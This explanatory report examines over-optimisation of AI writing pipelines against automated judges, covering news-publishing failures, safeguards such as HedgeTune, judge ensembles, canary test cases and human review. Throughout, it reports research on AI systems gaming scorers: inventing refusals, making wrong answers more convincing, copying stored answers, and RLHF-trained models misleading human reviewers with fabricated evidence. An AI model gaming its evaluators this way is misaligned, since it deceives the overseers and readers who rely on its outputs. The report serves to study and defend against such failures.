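The researchers chose the tactics themselves, so their experiment shows that a system can exploit AI reviewers, but not that optimisation would discover these tactics unaided. The convincing wrong answers in Zhou's 2026 training experiment and the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment from the same year, both described earlier, make such discovery more plausible. Neither experiment involved research papers, but a system that repeatedly revised its papers against a copy of an automated reviewer might find similar tricks.

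*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a test of machine-written papers with human reviewers. The company Sakana AI submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as planned, and its own staff judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The result shows that a paper can pass one review without meeting the standard its makers would apply themselves, though it provides little evidence about automated reviewing.

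### What the published failures prove

Blaming over-optimisation for an error in an automated story requires evidence that searching harder for a high score had stopped improving the stories or made them worse. None of the published cases of failure described here provides that evidence.

Prism's errors have a simpler explanation. Zachary Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's State of Local News Project, told Straight Arrow News that a model with few recent local sources will draw on old ones without detecting that they are old. The outlet's report does not mention scored drafts or repeated attempts. The robbery was real but misdated, so comparing the event's date with the publication date would have been a more relevant safeguard.

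Apple's suspended news summaries also look like ordinary error. In January 2025, some users of the BBC's app received an alert saying that the Spanish tennis player Rafael Nadal was Brazilian and gay. The Irish Times (2025) reports that an AI feature on Apple's newest iPhones generated the false summary, and that Apple suspended the feature after it had issued other false alerts. The article raises the possibility that competitive pressure led to the launch. That might explain why Apple released an unreliable feature, but competitive pressure is different from optimisation against a scorer, and there is no sign that such optimisation took place.

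Several cases in Tobitt's list happened because nobody did a basic check. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. A freelance writer had used an AI agent to create the list for a company that supplies material to newspapers, and the *Sun-Times* editorial team did not review it before it was printed. At the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, someone used the wrong AI tool to generate a fact box about an author and skipped the human check that the paper's rules require. The box contained false claims about the author's books and prizes.

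Il Sole 24 Ore describes a similar lapse at We-News, an Italian site with AI-generated articles, pictures and columnists. The site illustrated a story about Corsico, an inland town near Milan, with a sea view.

The main problem at Ventures Media, which publishes *Elle* in Belgium, was that it published AI-generated articles under the names and pictures of invented journalists. An executive said the articles had not had an editorial review, but a disclaimer the company later added to them says editors had reviewed and edited them. An outlet's statement that people check its work is therefore weak evidence unless the outlet also explains what those checks involve.

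Over-optimisation is plausible in a few cases, including that of Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites that published large numbers of AI-generated articles, some under invented bylines. One article began with a leftover line of model output introducing an article with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks to real, verified URLs", which suggests that the prompt set a target for the number of links. A generator can meet such a target without improving the article, but no published evidence shows that the network scored its drafts or kept retrying until they passed.

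Another group of cases involves a genuine automated scorer, the Google search ranking. Leading publishers removed or amended dozens of stories after Press Gazette revealed that UK and US media were widely quoting fake or dubious experts. Companies had apparently used these experts to get links from respected outlets, trying to exploit the weight Google gives such links and so raise their own sites' rankings. But people chose the strategy, and Tobitt gives no ranking data to show whether it worked or when the rankings stopped reflecting quality.

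| Case | Human review before publication | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Prism News: old events reported as new | None, according to the site | No sign |
| Apple: false alert about Nadal | None reported | No sign |
| *Sun-Times*: invented books | None by its editorial team | No sign |
| *Politiken*: false fact box | Required but skipped | No sign |
| We-News: wrong picture | None reported | No sign |
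| Ventures Media: invented journalists | Accounts conflict | No sign |
| Redazione Zero: misinterpreted fact-check | None | Plausible, because automated verifiers decide what to block |
| Brown Brothers Media: mass-produced articles | Accounts conflict | Plausible, because of the apparent link target |
| Fake experts in news stories | Editors published the stories | Plausible, because the target was a search ranking |
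| CNET: errors in financial explainers | Yes | No sign |
| McClatchy: confused allegations | Yes | No sign |

The last two cases show that human review does not always catch errors. CNET published 77 explainers written with the help of an AI tool, after editors had expanded and edited them. When someone pointed out errors in one, the company audited them all and corrected 41. At the newspaper group McClatchy, an AI tool that rewrites stories for different audiences mixed up the experiences of several women who had accused a politician of assault. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the journalists behind the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The newspaper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

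Many other entries in the list concern writers who broke an outlet's rules by using AI, or impostors who deceived its editors. Those cases provide little evidence about unattended pipelines.

A list of failures also doesn't show how often they happen, since it leaves out the stories that were fine. After the reading-list incident, Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute said in a CNN report carried by KVIA that the "really egregious cases have been few and far between". Automated publishing has grown since then, but Tobitt's list can't show whether the error rate has risen or fallen.

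The list also over-represents errors that are easy to recognise, such as a made-up book or a chatbot's reply left in the text. Over-optimisation tends to produce text that looks right to a judge, and sometimes to a reader. A fluent summary that leaves out an inconvenient finding is unlikely to cause a public scandal. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that over-optimisation is rare in automated publishing.

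An outlet could test whether retries reduce errors by keeping its rejected drafts, its scores and the number of tries behind each story. People could then check random samples of published stories and first drafts without knowing which was which. If the published stories had higher scores but no fewer errors, the retries would have wasted money. If errors were more common among stories that had needed many tries, the result would match the pattern in the last column of the retry table.

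## Which automated safeguards help, and how far?

An outlet that publishes without an editor can still partly protect its readers. It can limit the search for high scores, choose drafts more cautiously, improve the scorer, restrict what a revision may change, or add checks whose results the pipeline does not optimise.

### Limiting the search

The simplest safeguard is to generate fewer drafts. In the earlier example of invented statistics, publishing the best of two drafts instead of the best of eight cuts the share of affected summaries from about 15% to 4%. But the service loses much of the benefit of selection. In the example with random scoring noise, the winner of eight drafts is worth 1.27, compared with about 0.50 for the winner of two.

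Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the number of drafts at which quality peaks. The operator collects a sample of drafts with both their scores and a trusted measure of their quality, and converts each score to a rank u between 0 and 1. HedgeTune then solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where q(u) is again the average quality at rank u. The left-hand side is the rate at which the winner's average quality changes as n grows, so it is zero at the peak.

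Suppose q(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰, so quality rises with the score until the top 14% of the range, where it falls. The solution is n = 5.3, so the service should generate five drafts. The winner's average quality is 0.46 with one draft, 0.67 with five, 0.66 with eight and 0.41 with fifty. Slightly overshooting the peak lowers quality very little here, so a rough estimate of the peak would be good enough.

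HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks a draft at random but is more likely to pick higher-scoring ones. In the experiment with 60,000 responses and a scorer that was wrong only in its top 5%, the tuned version gained about 10% in true quality over ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 drafts. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small scorers to imitate a larger one, using data with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. With the tuned method, the larger scorer's ratings reached the peak and did not fall afterwards.

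HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could supply them, but the setting would then suit that judge, which may have its own errors. The summarising service could instead use the human assessments of all eight drafts that it already needs to test its judge. It would have to repeat this after changing the generator or the judge.

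Yano and colleagues tried to decide when to stop generating drafts without measuring their quality. As drafts arrive, their stopping rule fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other group has the wider spread, the rule estimates n*, the crossover point described earlier, and stops once the number of drafts reaches it. The rule never stops before 32 drafts because the formula is unreliable for small batches.

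| Result | Small Skywork scorer | Llama 3.1 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where accuracy eventually fell: 32 drafts | 15.8% | 19.0% |
| Same problems: 8,192 drafts, no stopping | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| Same problems: up to 8,192 drafts, with stopping | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| All problems: 8,192 drafts, no stopping | 37.3% | 34.3% |
| All problems: up to 8,192 drafts, with stopping | 37.3% | 35.0% |
| Drafts saved | 27.6% | 32.0% |

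The rule saved money and reduced the drop in accuracy, but accuracy on the affected problems still ended far below its level at 32 drafts. One likely reason is that n* can come long after accuracy peaks, as in the earlier worked example. The method also requires answers to be either right or wrong, which summaries rarely are. A service that generates eight drafts would also never reach the minimum of 32.

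In training, a KL penalty limits the search, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. In the experiments described earlier, it did not prevent the fall in quality with simple judges or stop answers from getting worse when training rewarded faithfulness.

### Choosing cautiously

Large searches go wrong partly because they turn up unusual drafts that the scorer misjudges. Yu and colleagues developed a method called caution that marks such drafts down. They trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal activity when it processes ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates how unusual a draft is. The pipeline then picks the draft with the highest value of

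$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computing costs about as much as the scoring itself.

The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 answers:

| Basis for choosing | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
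| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than made up for the damage from over-optimisation, beating the 79.3% that was the scorer's best result with any number of answers. On the two harder sets, ignoring the scorer and picking the most ordinary answer worked better. The penalty therefore carried over to other tasks better than the scores did, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K problems.

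In the laundry problem described earlier, caution moved the wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because of the answer's format. Yu and colleagues also found that larger networks made worse safeguards, even though they had about half the prediction error of smaller ones. Final accuracy was 78–80% with the larger networks and 81–82% with the smaller ones, because the larger networks also predicted unusual answers well.

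Caution measures familiarity rather than quality, so it could mark down an exceptionally good summary. It also offers no protection against faults common in the generator's ordinary output. For example, if training has already taught the generator to invent statistics, drafts with invented statistics are no longer unusual. An operator also needs access to the scorer's internal activity, which is rarely available when another company hosts the judge.

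### Improving the scorer

A stronger judge often delays over-optimisation, but in the training experiments it could not compensate for an incomplete rubric, and in one case it was so badly misled that its judgements hid the failure. A judge from another model family is not necessarily better at selecting outputs either. Kim had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus choose among eight versions of each of 75 financial tables, all produced by Gemini. On the scale from 0 to 1, the versions GPT-5.4 chose were on average 0.010 worse than the first version, and those Claude Opus chose were 0.005 worse.

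An operator can also have people label the winning drafts and then retrain the scorer on them. This should correct the particular mistakes that raised those drafts' scores. Yu and colleagues doubt that it can solve the problem, because collecting examples of good answers is much easier than listing every way to fool a scorer. They did not measure this, but it fits how selection works, since a new search will favour drafts that benefit from whatever mistakes remain in the retrained scorer.

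### Why several judges can share one mistake

Averaging the scores of several judges is a natural defence, because a draft that fools one judge may not fool the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose each judge's error on a draft is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is particular to that judge. If these parts are independent, the average of J judges has an error variance of

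$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 40% of its variance is shared across judges, averaging five judges reduces the standard deviation to 0.36. Averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.32. If the errors were fully independent, averaging five judges would reduce it to 0.22.

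Even a modest reduction is useful. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for errors with light tails, selecting the best of n drafts inflates the winning score by at most about √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error if that error is normally distributed. By that bound, five of these judges could score about 55 drafts with no more inflation than one judge scoring eight. This assumes that the errors stay the same as the search continues, but they would change if the generator learned to exploit the errors the judges share.

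Disagreement between judges can miss doubtful summaries because it reflects only u. A shared error moves every judge's score by the same amount. If all the judges overrate confident summaries by 0.1, they give exactly the scores they would give without that error if confident summaries really were 0.1 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can tell these situations apart without further assumptions.

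Real judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about what follows from a short text or what best explains it. The correct label for each question was the majority view of 100 people.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Expected from nine independent judges | Effective number of votes |
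|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | About 94% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | About 92% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | About 96% | 2.5 |

The last column comes from the formula

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. On MNLI, ρ was 0.39, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed on a label there, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges would almost never be wrong. Kohli identified the best single judge from the same questions, which flatters it a little, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI.

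*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes on the same kinds of question. Choosing different judges helped more than adding judges. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points when the researchers took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with individually weaker judges that made less similar errors. An operator would need human labels to find such replacements.

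Ensembles also give modest gains under optimisation. Afrin and Shihab used five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a typical single scorer and reduced the inflation of the winning score. More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat a plain average. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to better models.

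*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that ensembles of preference scorers reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their scorers differed from the start of training rather than only in the final stage, but all of the scorers still shared some errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run against several evaluators in which accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell while the combined reward kept increasing. In Zhou's experiment, three judges from different families still unanimously accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers.

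*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training against the average of J unbiased scorers approaches the best achievable quality as J grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√J. Unbiased scorers are hard to obtain, however, because judges can share a bias, such as rewarding confident prose.

### Holding a scorer back

A held-out scorer can reveal that a pipeline has started to exploit its main scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that tuning a model to one preference scorer did not improve its score from another, even though both scorers were trained on the same data. If the optimised score rises and the held-out score does not, the operator has a good reason to stop.

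Two rising scores are much weaker reassurance, since Zhou's held-out judge accepted more and more wrong answers. On open-ended tasks, it may not be clear which held-out scorer to believe. Afrin and Shihab compared two scorers from different model families and found that the scorers' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so an operator could draw opposite conclusions depending on which scorer they used.

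Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on how far selection could inflate the score. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs. A small publisher could not realistically collect that many.

### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule and always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a program could block any summary containing a number that does not appear in the source report. A persuasive style has no effect on such a program, but the rule may be too crude. It would reject "half" in place of the report's "50%" unless the program treated them as equal, and it would accept a number from the report even if the summary attached it to the wrong finding.

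Wahi built five layers of protection around the prompt optimiser whose failures an earlier section described:

| Layer | How it works | Main failure it prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment | The system under test has no access to files or tools | Copying stored answers |
| Separate roles | Different components diagnose faults, draft changes, grade them and apply them | A component approving its own change |
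| Mechanical checks | Fixed rules limit each change and require the new prompt to keep its output format | Broken or bloated prompts |
| Frozen test set | The optimiser never sees some of the cases, and the system reports only the overall pass rate on them | Overfitting to the test cases |
| Planted cases | Some cases have a reference answer that no honest analysis could produce | Cheating by any route that exposes the answers |

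The mechanical checks normally allow one new example and two edited instructions per change. They also reject any instruction to read files, search the web or run commands. A language model then grades the change, but it can't approve anything the mechanical checks have rejected. Finally, the system reruns the test cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

Over about fifty rounds, the safeguards led to 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that had passed both the mechanical checks and the model grading but then lowered the test pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only rerunning the tests exposed them. That step also used by far the most tokens, about 45 million in one run, compared with 15,000 for diagnosing the faults and drafting and grading the change.

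The total of 13 overstates how many failures the system prevented. Two rejections occurred because the drafting model's instructions allowed more new examples than the mechanical check did. The log also counts the empty rubric, even though the system adopted it.

If a test set includes planted cases, which Wahi calls canaries, a perfect score suggests cheating. On six sets of test cases, systems that could read stored answers scored 100%, while their scores without access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The summarising service could plant a test report whose reference summary mentions a finding missing from the report. A generator working honestly from the report would almost never include that finding. Wahi acknowledges that a system could still escape detection by cheating only on the other cases.

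Frozen test sets are useful only if they are large enough. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so one case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Frozen test sets also can't reveal that a prompt exploits the judge if the same judge scores the outputs.

Wahi lists three failures that no mechanical rule prevents. The first is a judge that ranks trivial faults above serious ones. One judge failed a contract review for missing a stray semicolon, even though the review had caught an illegal three-year term. A summariser's judge faces a similar decision when it weighs a missing side effect against a clumsy sentence. The second is a judge that rejects a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. The third is leniency, for which there is only a partial remedy that Wahi has not tested. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live login credentials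 and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

### Restricting what a revision may change

Kim's instruction to keep a table's structure reduced severe losses on financial tables without raising average quality. Seventeen tables had a severe loss under only one instruction, 15 of them under the general instruction to improve the table and two under the instruction to keep its structure. On tables from mixed documents, severe losses fell from six in 272 to two, which could be due to chance.

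In a smaller exploratory test, the instruction was an unreliable safeguard when the generator still received the judge's comments. Kim therefore recommends using a program to detect structural changes. In the original loop, 85.2% of severe declines involved a structural change.

A summarising service could do something similar by listing the numbers, names and qualifying phrases that disappear between versions. If the age limit "under 50" disappeared, as in the earlier example, the service could restore the previous version. This check would also block some useful cuts and protect any errors in the first draft.

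### What each safeguard would catch

The table applies the safeguards to four failures of the summarising service. The entries follow from how each safeguard works, because no experiment has compared them on this task.

| Safeguard | Invented statistic in one draft | Age limit lost in a revision | Side effect missing from all eight drafts | New prompt makes every draft overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
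| Two drafts instead of eight | Published less often | No | No | No |
| Marking down unusual drafts | Sometimes | Unlikely | No | No |
| More judges, averaged or held out | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Matching numbers to the report | Usually | No | No | No |
| Comparing each revision with the last | No | Usually | No | No |
| Instruction to preserve content | No | Makes it less likely | No | No |
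| Frozen test reports with the same judge | No | No | No | No |
| Planted cases | No | No | No | No |

The cheapest programs are best at catching the failures they were written for, and they complement each other. Frozen test reports and planted cases catch none of these four failures, but an operator who tunes prompts automatically still needs both safeguards to detect overfitting and copied answers.

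The missing side effect is the hardest to catch. Selection can't help when all eight drafts omit it, and comparing revisions can't reveal an omission that was there from the start. Asking a judge to check the summary for each of the report's facts would help only partly, since Fox and colleagues' best prompt for this failed to flag most of the incomplete medical notes.

### When a safeguard becomes a target

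A safeguard weakens once the pipeline learns to satisfy it. Suppose the number-matching program rejects a summary and the generator tries again with the reason for the rejection. The generator can pass by correcting the figure or by removing all figures. If the service also trains the generator on the summaries that pass, it may learn to remove figures routinely. Pham and colleagues' copying penalty similarly replaced copied answers with refusals.

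Wahi's system has this weakness too. When its grading model rejects a change, the drafting model can see the objections and try again, for up to three attempts. Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the grader. Using a check solely to stop publication or undo a change gives the generator less to exploit. Even then, an operator who keeps adjusting the pipeline until the check passes is optimising against it by hand.

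Even a check that nobody optimises against can't confirm a quality it does not measure. A summary could contain only accurate numbers, keep every qualification from its first draft and pass five judges, yet never mention that a tenth of patients got headaches. The operator could add a check for side effects, but would first have to know that summaries were leaving them out. The surest way to find out is for someone to read a summary alongside the report it summarises.

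## How well do human reviewers catch what the scorer missed?

Human reviewers who read each summary alongside its report are also imperfect evaluators. They miss some errors and object to some sound summaries. They help most when their mistakes differ from the judge's.

### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

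A judge can leave reviewers with mostly subtle errors, which are harder to catch. Suppose 100 summaries are wrong, half with a plain error and half with a subtle one, and the judge blocks 90% of those with plain errors and 20% of those with subtle ones. A reviewer then receives five summaries with plain errors and 40 with subtle ones. If the reviewer catches 82% of plain errors and 31% of subtle ones, they would have caught about 56 of the original 100, but they catch only 16 or 17 of the remaining 45. Their catch rate falls from 56% to 37%, although their skill is the same.

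Optimisation can make human review harder if the generator learns to write errors that look right. However, some tricks that fool an automated judge, such as the invented refusals described earlier, would be obvious to a person.

Serious errors also become rare as the pipeline improves, and people are bad at watching for rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, summarises well-documented findings that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. If a service publishes 20 summaries a day and one in a thousand contains a serious error, its reviewer will encounter a serious error about every 50 days.

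### Training that made reviewers worse

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against a scorer that imitates people's judgements.

In one task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two scorers, one that imitated people's assessments of such arguments and one that was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because the students who would review the programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

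They then recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to check each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. Reviewers earned more money for correct decisions. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Measure | Questions, specific scorer | Questions, general scorer | Programs |
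|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that reviewers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the specific scorer, reviewers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

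Reviewers put similar effort into checking both versions. They used the full three minutes on answers from each, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds compared with 540. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer wrote. One program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easier to find.

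### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the question-answering setup (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The scorers never received the passage, so they could not tell whether an argument was true. The model received so little of the passage that, in about 86–88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to answer. It could therefore earn a higher score only by sounding persuasive.

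For their critique, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general scorer. They gave both the model and the scorer the whole passage, used a newer Llama model, and let it reason before answering. They report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking did not return. Restoring the passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the reward hacking may have stopped partly because of the other changes.

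In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that many developers truncate long inputs and that real reviewers rarely have time to check a long source. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but think the experiment greatly exaggerates the effect. They object less to the programming result. About 30% of the problem descriptions in that task were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

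They did not repeat the human study. The original reviewers did accept more wrong answers after training, so the dispute is about whether ordinary training would produce such answers. The faulty version is still a useful warning for a publisher, because a judge that receives only the first few pages of a long report is in a similar position to those scorers. Training or selecting against that judge could favour summaries that merely sound well supported.

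### Automation bias

Reviewers can also go wrong because the text comes from a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by accepting an invented statistic because the judge approved it, and the second by overlooking a missing side effect because the judge's comments don't mention it.

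The size of the effect depends on who is reviewing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with West Point cadets on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

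*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. Experiments with paid participants may therefore underestimate professional editors.

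In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics, even though every table had an objectively correct answer. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because effort couldn't make up for the knowledge needed to catch the difficult errors.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which warning people that AI makes mistakes reduced their general trust in AI as a source but not the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning.

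How carefully reviewers read seems to affect how many errors they catch. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants did tasks that included summarising articles with the help of an AI. The researchers had told the AI to make plausible errors, and they counted how many ended up in the summaries. Careful participants took time to understand the task and looked closely at particular details. Those who relied too heavily on the AI copied whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading, and sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating over it.

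People may not notice when they check less carefully. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest and their confidence in the AI. Some lapses were deliberate, but others went unnoticed at the time, and even a long exchange with the AI could be mindless. A log showing that a reviewer opened every summary is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked them.

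### How an AI's explanation affects the reviewer

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to reviewing summaries alongside a judge's comments. In the study, 162 people each checked 15 AI answers about science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked by a search program, and the third had only an explanation from a second AI. The researchers had told this second AI to justify the answer, but it sometimes objected instead.

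| Information available | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates by assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers the third group accepted.

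The explanation reduced accuracy most on answers that were lists or summaries. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. The participants were members of the public, and professional editors might be less easily persuaded.

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 summaries, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment. Reviewers with the full source would stop 37 wrong summaries and 87 sound ones, reducing the share of published summaries that are wrong from 5% to 1.5%. Reviewers with only the AI's explanation would stop 20 wrong summaries and 18 sound ones, reducing that share to 3.1%. Both results are probably optimistic, since reviewers' attention may slip when errors are this rare.

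In the first case, about 70% of the reviewers' objections would be mistaken. A second person could re-examine the 124 rejected summaries with little effort, but an operator who lost patience with the false alarms might start to overrule the reviewers and lose the 37 correct objections as well.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better in content-creation tasks. Combining the two tended to improve the result when people alone did better than the AI alone, and to worsen it when the AI did better.

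The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most used systems much weaker than today's. Better AI could make it harder for a person to add anything, because the AI will more often be the better of the two. However, the experiments compare the human-AI combination with whichever does better alone, so a combination that does worse than the editor alone can still improve on the pipeline's unreviewed text.

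An editor can spoil a good summary, just as automated revision can, and the risk is greatest when most summaries are already sound. A reviewer who can only block a summary may delay a good one but can't introduce a false claim.

Whether a person or an AI judge is better also depends on the kind of error. AI judges often miss omissions, so a reviewer who knows what a report found could help a lot even if the AI judge is more accurate overall.

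### Checking your own story

In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. He is a professor at the University of Bergen and directs a media research centre that receives funding from two of them, the newspaper Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media. He is also preparing a grant application with the third, a small local paper called Fjell-Ljom.

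VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, uses an AI model to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions first. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The rejection rate shows how much work the second model saves journalists, but not how many of its rejections were right or how many errors it missed.

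At Bergens Tidende, reporters write 15 to 20 stories a day, and AI produces a short version of each. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that checking it takes the reporter from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version takes the reporter three to five minutes. At the upper end, the two checks together take about as long as writing it, so the saving is clearest in the reporter's own time.

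Vold thinks about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because its grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. He says hallucinated claims almost never occur, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. These are one editor's estimates, and nobody has measured the actual rates. The one-in-ten figure also leaves out errors that both the reporter and the editor missed.

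Trattner attributes the quick checks to the reporter's knowledge of the story. Someone else would have to read the article and work out what mattered before comparing the summary with it. The reporter can start with the comparison and recognise a missing point without searching for it. However, a reporter who got a fact wrong in the story is unlikely to notice it in the summary.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Vold was talking about summaries of finished articles. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a knowledgeable checker may find them faster, but he can't separate the two effects.

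### Fifty stories a day

Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. They covered subjects including share prices, cybersecurity, AI drug research and dog breeds. Most of the site's articles were rewrites from other sources. Waugh estimates that the reporter produces about 20,000 words a day.

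Someone producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day has about nine minutes to find, write and check each one. Reading 20,000 words once, at a typical 240 words a minute, takes nearly an hour and a half, not including time to check sources. A reporter at Bergens Tidende can check a summary in seconds after spending hours on the story, but nobody can know 52 stories a day that well.

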